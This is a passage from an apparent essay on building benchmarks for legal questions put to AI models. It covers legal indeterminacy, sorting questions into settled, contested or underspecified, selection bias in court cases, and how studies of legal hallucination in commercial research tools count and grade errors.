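| Dworkin | Almost certainly, though nobody may be able to prove it | "Valid" or "invalid", with the builder's argument |
| Critical legal scholars | No, because a judge can justify either result | Both answers, with authorities for each |
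| Solum | Perhaps not, but the law excludes most imaginable results | Every result that the law permits |
| Leiter | No, if legal reasons justify both results | Both answers, with forecasts of the ruling scored separately |
| Endicott | No, if the contract is a true borderline case | "Open", with clear cases marked on either side |
| Waldron | People will go on disputing it, because they value different things | The competing ideas of sacrilege and what follows from each |
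| Supervaluation | No, if admissible readings give different results | "Open", but "valid or not valid" is true |

Almost all of the theories would rule out a reply that said Tom's contract was valid because the statute applied only to marriages. Only someone who thought that the law never excludes anything could accept it. The theories differ on how to treat a reply that says only "the contract is valid".

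### What turns on the choice

Suppose five of the seven experts on a panel think a contract is invalid, and a model's answer is that it is valid. If Dworkin is right, the model may be correct and the five experts mistaken. Counting votes would show what the experts believe, but not that the model's answer is wrong. If the question has no right answer, the model is wrong if its answer means that the law makes the contract valid. The five experts are also wrong if they say that the law makes it invalid.

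The choice of theory also affects how confident a model should be. The Omniscience Index deducts a point for each wrong answer. Under such a rule, a model with good grounds for 70% confidence in "valid" can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for that answer if the theory holds that either "valid" or "invalid" is right. If the theory holds that neither is right, both answers lose a point, and the model does better to say that the question is open. Nobody can tell from the scores which theory is correct, because the benchmark's builder had to assume one to calculate them.

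A builder who waits for the highest court to rule still has to choose between the theories before treating the ruling as proof that an earlier answer was untrue. Suppose a lawyer said in 1930 that an aircraft was a "vehicle" under the federal theft law, and the Supreme Court decided in 1931 that it was not. For Dworkin, either the lawyer or the Court may have been wrong about the law as it stood in 1930. For Hart, if an aircraft was in the fringe, the question had no right answer until the Court ruled. Under both theories, a builder can still score forecasts, and the lawyer made a bad one if she expected the Court to agree with her.

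A model that replies that a legal question has no right answer is making a substantive claim, even if the reply seems safe. The claim is true only if Dworkin is wrong about the case. He distinguishes it sharply from being uncertain, because it implies that the arguments on each side are equally good, or that nothing could make one side better. A lawyer who merely cannot decide has no grounds for saying either. The reply "Courts have not settled this, and there are serious arguments on both sides" is true whichever theory is correct.

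### Where an evaluator can stay neutral

Much of grading does not depend on whether legal questions have right answers. Waldron argued in "The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity" (1992) that even if moral questions have right answers, judges who disagree about them have no agreed method for finding out who is right, so each must still rely on her own opinion. Graders likewise cannot look up the truth about Tom's contract, even if there is one, but they can build most of a test from things they can look up.

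Besides checking cases and quotations, graders can fail an answer that is false on every admissible reading, contradicts itself, or describes a contested question as settled. If a model writes that all courts agree when two appeal courts have disagreed, its claim about the courts is false, and both Hart and Dworkin would mark it wrong.

A grader cannot stay neutral between these theories when marking a plain "yes" or "no" answer to a contested question. If the builder gives the question a single gold label, she assumes that it has a right answer and that she has found it. If she labels it "open" and fails every reply that commits to an answer, she assumes that it has none. If she treats the majority view as correct, she assumes that experts' agreement makes an answer true, which none of these theories holds. She also takes a side when she decides what counts as a legal reason, since an answer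 based on fairness may be good law for Dworkin but only sensible policy for Hart.

A builder who asks experts which theory is right will probably still have to choose one herself. *Constitutional Interpretation*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the divisions on the US Supreme Court as disputes about how determinate legal texts are. If the justices disagree about whether a text has one answer, a panel of lawyers probably will too. Instead of choosing, she can score the contested questions twice, once with her best single answers as the key and once with "open" as the key. If one model beats another both times, the ranking does not depend on which of the two keys she uses. If the order changes, she should publish both results and say which assumption produced each.

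## Sorting questions into settled, contested and underspecified

To score contested questions under two answer keys, a builder must first know which questions are contested. The others are either settled, meaning that competent experts who know the sources agree on the answer, or underspecified, meaning that the answer depends on missing context, such as a place or a date. The builder has to supply that context before she counts disagreements, because two experts with different states in mind will give different answers to the same question.

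### Fixing the place, the date and the definition

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its income limits vary by state and over time, so "What is the income limit for a parent?" has many right answers. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) gives each rule of this kind a four-part index.

| Part of the index | Medicaid example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The income limit for parents, as a percentage of the federal poverty level |
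| Jurisdiction | Oklahoma |
| Time | July 2025 |
| Definition | Whether the figure includes a standard allowance of five percentage points |

An answer is correct if it matches the value the rule sets at that index, so the same number can be right for one index and wrong for another. When tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 incorrectly gave 41% as the answer to the Oklahoma question. But 41% was Iowa's limit in July 2025, Oklahoma's limit in 2018, and Oklahoma's limit in 2022 if one treats the five-point allowance the other way. A grader with a list of other states' limits would conclude that the model had mixed up Oklahoma and Iowa, while a grader with a list of Oklahoma's old limits would conclude that it had used an outdated one.

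Feng measured how much such conclusions depend on the grader's list. Nine models each answered 153 Medicaid questions twice, and Feng kept the answers that stayed the same, of which 981 were wrong. When the list held only other states' current limits, 575 of the wrong answers (58.6%) looked like confusions with another state. Feng then added the past limits of the state in question, its figures under the other definition, other numbers from its published tables and some federal figures. With this longer list, 325 of the same 981 answers (33.1%) matched only other states' limits. The other 250 of the 575 also matched an added figure.

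Part of that fall is coincidence, because a longer list of rules will match more numbers by chance. To estimate how much, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and counted again. The share still fell by about 15 points. The remaining 10 or so of the original 25.5 points are evidence of a link between the wrong answers and the records of the state in the question. Four of the nine models account for most of that remainder.

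In another experiment, Feng knew the source of the wrong answers because the prompt included the 2018 limit for the state in question, and the models usually repeated it. When these answers were compared with a list of only other states' limits, half matched nothing and the other half looked like confusions with another state. Both explanations were wrong, since the answers came from the state's own 2018 limit. Yes-or-no questions hide the source even more. When Feng asked whether a state's limit was above some threshold, each wrong answer matched the rules of dozens of states. A builder who wants to know why a model went wrong should therefore ask it for the rule and the date along with the verdict.

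Feng studies models' errors, but the index works just as well on a disagreement between two people. If one benefits adviser says 41% and another says something else, the builder can ask each which state, date and definition they had in mind, then put the same completed question to both. Completing the question also removes some conflicts between courts. When two US appeals courts read a federal statute in opposite ways, what a trial court in one of their regions must do is settled, but what the statute means for the whole country is still contested.

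The index is most useful where an official table lists the values, and no such table exists for reasonable notice. The definition needs particular care. The builder can choose whether a Medicaid figure includes the five-point allowance, because that is a convention for reporting the answer, but she cannot choose a meaning for "reasonable", because that meaning is the point the lawyers dispute.

### Signs that experts disagree

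Once the context is fixed, the builder can look for evidence of disagreement in court records or ask experts directly. Either source can make disagreement seem greater or smaller than it is.

| Sign | Why it may appear when the question is settled | Why it may be missing when the question is contested |
|---|---|---|
| Split decision | The dissenting judge made a mistake, or disagreed about something else | The judges preferred to present a united front |
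| Conflict between courts | The courts applied different versions of a statute, or a higher court has since resolved the conflict | Only one court has faced the question |
| Reversal on appeal | The lower court overlooked a binding case, or new evidence came to light | The losing side could not afford to appeal |
| Disagreement in a survey of experts | Some of the experts assumed different facts, or do not work in the field | The panel is small, or its members all learned the subject the same way |

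Split decisions are the easiest of these to find, but the builder has to read the opinions as well as count the votes, because judges vote on who wins and a test question is usually about one point of law. A dissenting judge may conclude that the court had no power to hear the appeal, without interpreting the disputed statute. Or five judges may all rule against a supplier, three because the notice was too short and two because the contract did not allow the supplier to leave at all. The decision is then unanimous even though the judges have not agreed about the notice.

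A dissent may also be plain wrong, for example because the judge relied on a provision the legislature had repealed. Even a well-argued dissent shows only that the question is contested. As Dworkin argued, disagreement does not show that there is no right answer.

Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) studies how much one can learn from judges' decisions without first agreeing on what the law requires. A draft of the article imagines a court whose two judges never disagree but decide every case wrongly. Adding a third judge who decides every case correctly increases disagreement but lowers the error rate. Real judges who sit together also discuss their cases and may feel pressure to reach a consensus, so seven matching votes are not seven independent opinions. The opinions of a panel of lawyers who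 all learned a rule from the same textbook are not independent either.

Surveys avoid some of this, because the builder can collect each answer before the experts talk to one another. But Fischman lists critics' objections that a judge who fills in a questionnaire hears no advocates, writes no opinion and affects no real person. Some judges may also refuse to take part if they suspect the results will support reforms they dislike. Fischman considers sentencing councils more credible. In these, each judge recommends a sentence for an actual offender before the group discusses the recommendations. To make a survey more like this, a builder could give her experts the best arguments for both sides and ask for short written reasons.

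Small panels miss a lot of disagreement. If one specialist in five holds the minority view, five specialists picked at random will all hold the majority view about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and the builder would then file a contested question as settled.

### Why court cases are a skewed sample

Split decisions, conflicts and reversals can only come from disputes that reach a court, and most disputes do not. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, the classic economic account of which disputes do, Priest and Klein (1984) hypothesized that litigated disputes are "neither a random nor a representative sample of the set of all disputes".

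Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model behind it. Picture all disputes on a line, from those where the defendant behaved impeccably to those where the defendant behaved terribly, with the legal standard somewhere in between. The plaintiff wins every case on the far side of the standard. Each party knows where the standard is but can only estimate where their own case lies, with some error. They go to trial if

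*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *P*_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is what a trial would cost the two of them together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the sum at stake. If a trial would cost $20,000 more than a settlement in a dispute over $100,000, they go to trial only when their estimates are more than 20 percentage points apart.

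The two parties are most likely to be that far apart in a close case. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation (a typical error) further towards innocence. Their estimates of the plaintiff's chances are then 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points, and they go to trial. In a case two standard deviations further towards innocence, the same errors would produce estimates of about 2% and 0.1%. Both parties would know the plaintiff will almost certainly lose, so they would settle.

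Priest and Klein are best known for also predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee report that most other models and most of the evidence do not support this prediction. The more basic claim that trials are unrepresentative has much stronger support. In one study Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and claims without one 23% of the time. Another study used a period in the thirteenth century when judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the cases that had not settled and 37% of those that had. In at least one exception, a comparison of trial awards and settlements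 in New York City found little or no difference between them.

The malpractice result shows that cases that go to trial are not always close. Weak claims went to trial more often than strong ones, perhaps because the doctors had more to lose or knew more about what had happened. Tried cases are therefore a skewed sample, but the builder cannot assume that they are skewed towards hard questions in every field. The size of the skew probably also varies by country, since Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or less elsewhere.

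The problem extends beyond trials. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), which compares published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, makes the same point about disputes selected for appeal. *Trouble with Cases* argues that the goals and incentives of litigation tend to bring forward atypical disputes, so courts that base policy on them work from a distorted picture of what they are regulating. A benchmark built from reported appeals has the same weakness. If 60% of its questions are contested, the share among questions people bring to lawyers may still be different. To find that share, the builder would need a sample of those questions from a law firm or an advice centre.

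### What judges' decision rates reveal

Many judges sit alone, so nobody can see how a colleague would have decided the same case. Fischman shows that judges' decision rates still put limits on how often they would disagree, if they hear similar mixes of cases. Courts often ensure this by assigning cases at random.

Take one judge who rules for claimants in 40% of cases and another who does so in 60%, and imagine that both decide the same 100 cases. Let *x* be the number in which both rule for the claimant. The first judge rules for the claimant alone in 40 − *x* cases and the second in 60 − *x*, so they disagree in 100 − 2*x*. Since *x* cannot be more than 40, they disagree in at least 20 cases. If *x* is zero, they disagree in all 100. For any two judges with rates *p* and *q*, the rate of disagreement *D* satisfies

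|*p* − *q*| ≤ *D* ≤ the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*

Fischman checked this against two judges whose votes are public. In the US Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Those two rates imply only that they disagreed in 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%.

Equal rates don't prove agreement. Two judges who each rule for claimants half the time may agree on every case or on none. Splitting the cases by type can help show which. For example, half the cases might be housing claims and half employment claims. If one judge upholds every housing claim and no employment claim, and the other does the reverse, both have an overall rate of 50%, but their rates within each type show that they disagree on every case.

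Disagreement between judges may mean that one of them is wrong or that the law leaves the case open. Decision rates cannot separate these possibilities, but they do rule out some combinations of error and indeterminacy. In the 40% and 60% example, if every case has one right answer, at least one judge is wrong in each of the 20 disputed cases, which makes at least 20 errors in 200 decisions, or 10%. If neither judge ever errs, at least 20% of the cases must be indeterminate. More generally, if a share *i* of the cases is indeterminate, the average error rate is at least (20% − *i*)/2. Both a follower of Dworkin, who will attribute the gap to error, and a critical legal scholar, who will attribute it to indeterminacy, can accept this formula.

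Fischman applied the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York Immigration Court in 2003. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, one granted 89% and another 2%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on between 29% and 52% of cases. If every claim had a right answer, the judges got at least 20% wrong. If a fifth of the claims were indeterminate, they still got at least 10% wrong. For the judges to have made no errors, 84% of the claims would have to be indeterminate.

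The same figures imply that at most 16% of the claims were easy, if an easy case is one that all of these judges would decide the same way. The figures come from the draft, in which Fischman warns of a flaw in how he calculated the margins of error, though he expects the correction to change little. They also reflect differences in how readily judges believed an applicant's story, as well as disagreements about law.

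This gives the builder a check on her own sorting, though it doesn't identify which claims were contested. If she has classified 95% of a set of cases as settled, and two judges judging random samples from it differ by 20 points, either at least one judge is making many mistakes or she has missed some contested questions.

### A ruling that does not exist

Some builders avoid asking experts by treating the court's decision as the answer, but they then have to choose which court's decision to use. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) examines this problem at the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and a small number go on to the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges and the final word. The dataset held 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial. Steging and Zbiegień took the Grand Chamber's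 rulings as ground truth, but nobody knows how it would have ruled on the 5,902 Chamber cases.

Label indeterminacy means that the outcome to be used as a label is unknown because something, such as a settlement or a decision not to appeal, kept it from happening. Legal indeterminacy means that the law supplies no single right answer, and a case can have either kind without the other. If a state held a criminal trial without telling the defendant, every specialist might agree that this was unfair even though the Grand Chamber never heard the case, so the label would be missing although the law was clear. When the Grand Chamber splits nine to eight, its decision provides a label, but the law may still have left the question open.

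Steging and Zbiegień compared nine ways of filling in or avoiding the missing labels. Each depends on an assumption that nobody can verify.

| What to do with the Chamber cases | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's outcome | The Grand Chamber would have agreed |
| Leave the cases out | Cases that reach the Grand Chamber are like the rest |
| Leave them out and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | Any case could have reached the Grand Chamber, and the data record everything that affects which ones do |
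| Copy the outcome of the most similar Grand Chamber case | Similar wording means a similar result in law |
| Enter the case seven times, once with each judge's vote | All seven votes are equally valid |
| Use the share of judges who found a violation | An average of the votes means something |
| Record a violation if any judge found one | Any judge who finds a violation is right |
| Record no violation if any judge found none | Any judge who finds no violation is right |
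| Keep only unanimous cases | Unanimous judges are right |

Steging and Zbiegień trained the same text classifier with each method, on seven different samples of cases from before 2015, and tested it on later cases. The method made a large difference to individual predictions. For one Chamber case, the average score for a violation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 when one judge's vote was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when the training data included only unanimous cases. Another case's score also differed by 0.91 between two methods. They examined both cases and found no clear reason for such large differences.

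The methods ranked differently depending on which court's cases they were tested on. On a correlation score where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the method that kept the Chamber's outcomes scored −5 on Grand Chamber cases and 14 on Chamber cases. The method that left out the Chamber cases scored 19 on Grand Chamber cases and 0 on Chamber cases.

These scores are too imprecise to show which method is best, and Steging and Zbiegień do not claim that they do. The Grand Chamber test set has only 34 cases, so each case changes accuracy by about three percentage points. The score of 19 had a standard deviation of 20 across the seven training samples. The methods also use different amounts of training data. Without the Chamber cases, each training sample has only 116 cases, which may explain some of the change in behaviour. Still, the swings in individual predictions are a good reason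 to distrust an answer key that treats every final judgment alike.

A builder can avoid most of the trouble by naming the court in the label. Anyone can look up whether "the Chamber found a violation in 2016", but "there was a violation" is a conclusion of law, and the builder needs evidence that experts agree on it before she files it as settled. The shortcut of keeping only unanimous cases assumes, as every use of unanimity does, that judges who agree are not repeating a shared mistake.

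### Assigning the class

Some questions will not fit any of the three classes, at least not yet. A new statute may have no reported cases, or the only two specialists may be former colleagues. *Empirical Doctrine* goes further, arguing that no imaginable empirical method could measure how determinate legal doctrine is. Fischman's bounds are compatible with that claim, since they give a figure for indeterminacy only with an assumption about error. But the builder needs only to find out whether experts agree, which is easier than measuring determinacy, and she should have a separate category for questions where she can't.

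The "cannot tell" class describes the builder's evidence, whereas "indeterminate" is a claim about the law. Without this class, builders tend to label doubtful questions as settled, because a search can find no disagreement either when the experts agree or when nobody has asked them. The builder should start at the top of the table below and return there whenever she changes the question.

| What the builder finds | Class | Example | What to do next |
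|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes with a place, date or reporting convention that the question leaves out | Underspecified | The Medicaid income limit for a parent, with no state or date | Add the context and sort the question again |
| Specialists disagree, but one side has overlooked a repeal or a binding case | Cannot tell yet | A dissent that relies on a repealed provision | Show both sides the missing source and ask again |
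| Specialists who know the sources still disagree about the point | Contested | Whether three weeks was reasonable notice from the supplier | Record each position and the authorities for it |
| Specialists who answered independently agree, and a search finds no unresolved conflict | Settled | Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025, under a stated definition | Write a gold label with its place and date, and check it again when the law changes |
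| Specialists agree, but the courts are in unresolved conflict on the same point | Cannot tell | A small panel from one region, where appeal courts elsewhere disagree | Ask specialists from the other regions |
| There are too few specialists or decisions to judge | Cannot tell | A new statute that no court has interpreted | Leave the question out of the main score and publish how many such questions there are |

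## Separating checkable facts from interpretive claims

Much of the answer to a contested question may be uncontested. A model might tell the supplier that three weeks was too short and cite two cases. Its claims about the cases' names, dates and wording are checkable, because anyone can confirm or refute them from a record without making a contested judgment. "Three weeks was too short" is an interpretive claim, because its truth depends on a judgment that experts may dispute. A builder who can separate the two kinds of claim can score much of an answer even when she cannot write a gold label for the question.

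### How graders split an answer into claims

In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a model's biography of a person into short factual statements and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses a language model to rewrite each statement so that it makes sense on its own and then search the web for evidence. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) describes two later methods. FENICE identifies the passage that supports each claim. RefChecker splits each claim into a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "the court / affirmed / the judgment", and compares the result with a reference text.

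A builder who adopts this approach today would work through these steps:

1. A language model divides the answer into the smallest statements that a grader could verify separately.
2. The model rewrites each statement so that it names its own subject, place and date.
3. A person or a model sets aside statements that no record could confirm.
4. A grader compares each remaining statement with a source and marks it supported, contradicted or not addressed.
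5. The builder calculates the share of claims that are faulty, the share of answers with at least one faulty claim, or both.

Splitting a text into separate claims can lose the context that gives a sentence its meaning. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools. One tool stated that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. A checker that compared only the words about intellectual property, and not whose position they described, would mark the claim as supported.

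Claims can also be too small to preserve the answer's meaning. Suppose an answer says that a customer's promise to pay a builder more is not binding unless the builder gives something new in return. Splitting this at "unless" produces one claim that is too broad (the promise is not binding) and another that the answer never made (the builder gives something new in return). Small claims also distort the score. If an answer makes 19 trivial true claims about who signed the contract and when, and one false claim about the legal conclusion, 95% of its claims are true.

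When opinions aren't separated from checkable facts, the verdict on an opinion can depend on which source a search ranks first. A program that searches the web for "three weeks is unreasonable notice" may find a law firm's article that takes the buyer's side and mark the claim as supported. If a different firm's article had ranked first, the program might have marked the claim as contradicted.

### A ladder for legal answers

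A legal answer that relies on a source makes several claims about it, and each is harder to check than the one before.

| Step | What a grader needs | A mistake that is easy to prove | Where judgment comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A database of cases and statutes | A paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that is not in the rules | Almost nowhere |
| The answer quotes it correctly | The text | A quotation that drops the word "not" | Whether a cut changes the sense |
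| Its author, date and status are right | Court records and a list of later cases that cite it | An opinion credited to a judge who never existed | Whether a later case overruled this point or another one |
| The answer states its holding fairly | The whole opinion and a trained reader | The opposite of what the court decided | How broadly to state the rule |
| It applies here | The facts, place and date of the new dispute | A case on tax court deadlines cited for a bankruptcy deadline | Whether a difference in the facts matters |
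| The conclusion follows | Everything above, plus the authorities on the other side | A conclusion that contradicts the answer's own premises | How to weigh authorities that conflict |

The invented paragraph, the fictional judge, the reversed holding and the tax court case are all mistakes that Magesh and colleagues found in the tools' answers.

A program alone can check the most clear-cut factual claims. For *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) wrote 120 questions about which article of a data protection law covers a given subject, half on the EU's GDPR and half on its Saudi counterpart. A script compared each reply with an index of the articles. It distinguished between wrong articles, article numbers that do not exist, and the repealed Article 32 of the Saudi law. On direct questions, three freely available models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the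 GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Whether the questions were in Arabic or English made little difference. Of the models' fabricated citations, 91% came with a stated confidence above 0.8.

The study tested free models, and usage limits cut the sample from 720 planned replies to 372, so the results do not show how the leading models perform. They do show that a good score on one country's law is a poor predictor of the score on another's. The test is also narrow because, as Alrajeh notes, a model can cite the right article and misunderstand it.

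The third step is the first that requires judgment. Westlaw, one of the two main US legal databases, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. A case may contain a dozen points, so a lawyer still has to read the later decision to find out which points the flag concerns.

Magesh and colleagues decided that they had to grade by hand from the fourth step up, for two reasons. The models of the time could not reliably tell a holding from a judge's passing remarks, though newer models may do better. Also, the cited document often contains no sign of the error, because a later case has replaced it or because it does not bind the court in question. A program that compares a claim only with its cited source will miss such errors, even if it uses a better model.

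### The 202 questions and how the graders marked them

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. In 2023 and 2024 both began selling tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Both companies presented this as a remedy for hallucination. Magesh and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without a database. They publicly registered their questions before the evaluation, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools failed.

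| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions, and questions about what a case held |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
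| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

Graders marked a response correct if it was accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contained any factual error. They then examined the citations in the correct responses. A response was grounded if it supported its key factual claims with valid citations to relevant legal documents, and ungrounded if it did not cite a source for them. It was misgrounded if it misinterpreted the source or cited one that did not apply. The paper illustrates these grades with replies to a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

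| Reply | Grade | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

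The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. The last column below excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

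Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI on the headline hallucination rate only because it so often gave no usable answer. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers and has no direct access to cases and statutes. Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, and one error anywhere made the whole answer count as a hallucination. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If every claim had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, 26% of answers with ten claims would contain an error, as would 46% of answers with twenty.

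To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 of the responses using only the written instructions. The two sets of final labels agreed in 41 of the 48 cases (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. This is good agreement for legal work, but the figure combines questions about who wrote an opinion with questions about what a ruling means, so agreement on the second kind may be lower.

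### The vendors' definitions and objections

The companies used "hallucination" more narrowly. Magesh and colleagues report that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant plausible responses that are "completely false". In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis says it promised "not perfection" but only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations.

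That promise covers little more than the first step on the ladder. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that no court had overturned. But it relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, so it gave the wrong legal test. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and never hallucinate under the narrow definition.

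Some objections to the study were stronger. Its first version, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the researchers still quoted an executive's claim that RAG cut that product's hallucinations "to nearly zero", and compared the claim with results for Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement on infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters added that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research on cases and statutes. The company then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product, which hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

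Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90%. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. The company suspected that the researchers had used types of question its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis also told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024).

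Both sets of figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and write that their rate does not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. They wanted to know whether RAG had solved hallucination, and a rate of 17% is enough to show that it had not. To find the everyday rate, someone independent would have to grade the tools' answers to a random sample of customers' questions, which only the companies have.

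### Why the published rates differ so much

Three studies of legal hallucination report rates from about 1% to 88%, largely because they count different things.

| Study | What it tested | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Legal Fictions* | Models with no database, on randomly chosen US federal cases | An answer at odds with the facts of the case | 58% to 88% of answers |
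| Magesh and colleagues | Three commercial tools, on 202 hard questions | An answer with any false statement or misused source | 17% to 33% of answers |
| Das and colleagues | Eight RAG systems, on the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code | A claim that the evidence does not support | 1.2% to 17.9% of claims, or 8.3% to 48.3% of answers |

In the first row, GPT-4 has the lowest of the 2024 figures and Llama 2 the highest. The questions ranged from whether a case exists to how it relates to another precedent. The models did better on newer and better-known cases, so a test using only famous cases would have produced lower error rates. Both the questions and the technology changed between the first two rows, so the fall from 58% to 17% doesn't measure progress.

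Das and colleagues combined two methods of retrieving documents with four language models, the newest of which was GPT-5, and asked the resulting systems 317 questions. One system paired GPT-5 with BM25, which retrieves documents by matching keywords. Its answers about the GDPR contained an average of 17.9 claims. Only 1.5% of these claims were unsupported by the evidence, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The system's maker could truthfully advertise either figure, but a lawyer who wants to know how often she can use an answer unchanged needs the second.

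When GPT-4 used the same retrieval method on the GDPR, 46 of its 149 answers contained a faulty claim, and 32 of those contained only one. Checking claim by claim therefore shows someone correcting an answer where to look.

In this study, Das and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if the evidence either contradicts it or does not address it. Magesh and colleagues would have labelled a true claim with no citation "incomplete". Das and colleagues also give "strict" rates, which are meant to count only contradicted claims, but these are hard to interpret. On the civil code, 8.3% of the answers from GPT-5 with BM25 had a claim that was unsupported or contradicted, yet 16.6% had one that was contradicted, which is impossible if both figures use the same labels. The two measures come from different earlier papers, so they may rest on different labels, and subtracting one from the other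 would not give the share of claims that the evidence does not address.

A legal expert wrote another 142 questions as a check. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held, and the small Llama model again did badly. But GPT-5 with BM25, which had the lowest rate of faulty answers on the original civil code questions, gave faulty answers to 33.8% of the expert's civil code questions, tying for second worst of the six systems tested. A ranking from one set of questions is therefore not a reliable guide for a buyer.

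### Why a different passage may be just as good

All these studies compare claims with legal sources. Another common method compares a model's text with human writing. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) examines a task in which a model writes the next paragraph of a judicial opinion, given the preceding text and extracts from the cases cited in the original paragraph. The usual metrics reward similarity to the judge's paragraph. Hou and colleagues object that lawyers can write an acceptable analysis in many ways, so they call differences from the judge's version "gaps" and sort them into three groups.

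| Kind of gap | Example | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic gap | The paragraph repeats itself, or uses the wrong citation format | Yes, in their scheme |
| Citation content mismatch | The paragraph attributes to a case something it does not support | Yes |
| Target mismatch | The judge listed three cases after one sentence, and the model discusses each in turn | No |

They gave existing models up to 20 labelled examples and asked them to classify further paragraphs, rather than training a new model. They ran one of these detectors on 500 paragraphs from GPT-4o and 500 from Llama 3, and it found a gap in about 96% of them and a hallucination in about 80%. A test that counted every departure from the judge's text as an error would therefore also have marked as wrong the other 16% or so, which only organised the material differently.

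The 80% figure is still too high if "hallucination" means a false statement, because it includes repetition and bad formatting. About 61% of the paragraphs misused a citation, which is closer to making a false statement. Both figures are rough because the detectors were tested on only 20 paragraphs and made frequent mistakes.

One kind of target mismatch is also more serious than Hou and colleagues suggest. If the judge wrote that one case had reversed another, and the model discusses both without mentioning the reversal, their scheme treats the difference as acceptable. A reader could wrongly conclude that both cases are still good law.

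### One answer, claim by claim

James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden. A girl was hurt on it, her father sued, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him. The policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping". Snell sued the insurer and lost, then lost again on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Alabama. Branch (2024) gave the court's reasons in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. Another judge, Kevin Newsom, joined that opinion and wrote a separate one about asking chatbots what "landscaping" means.

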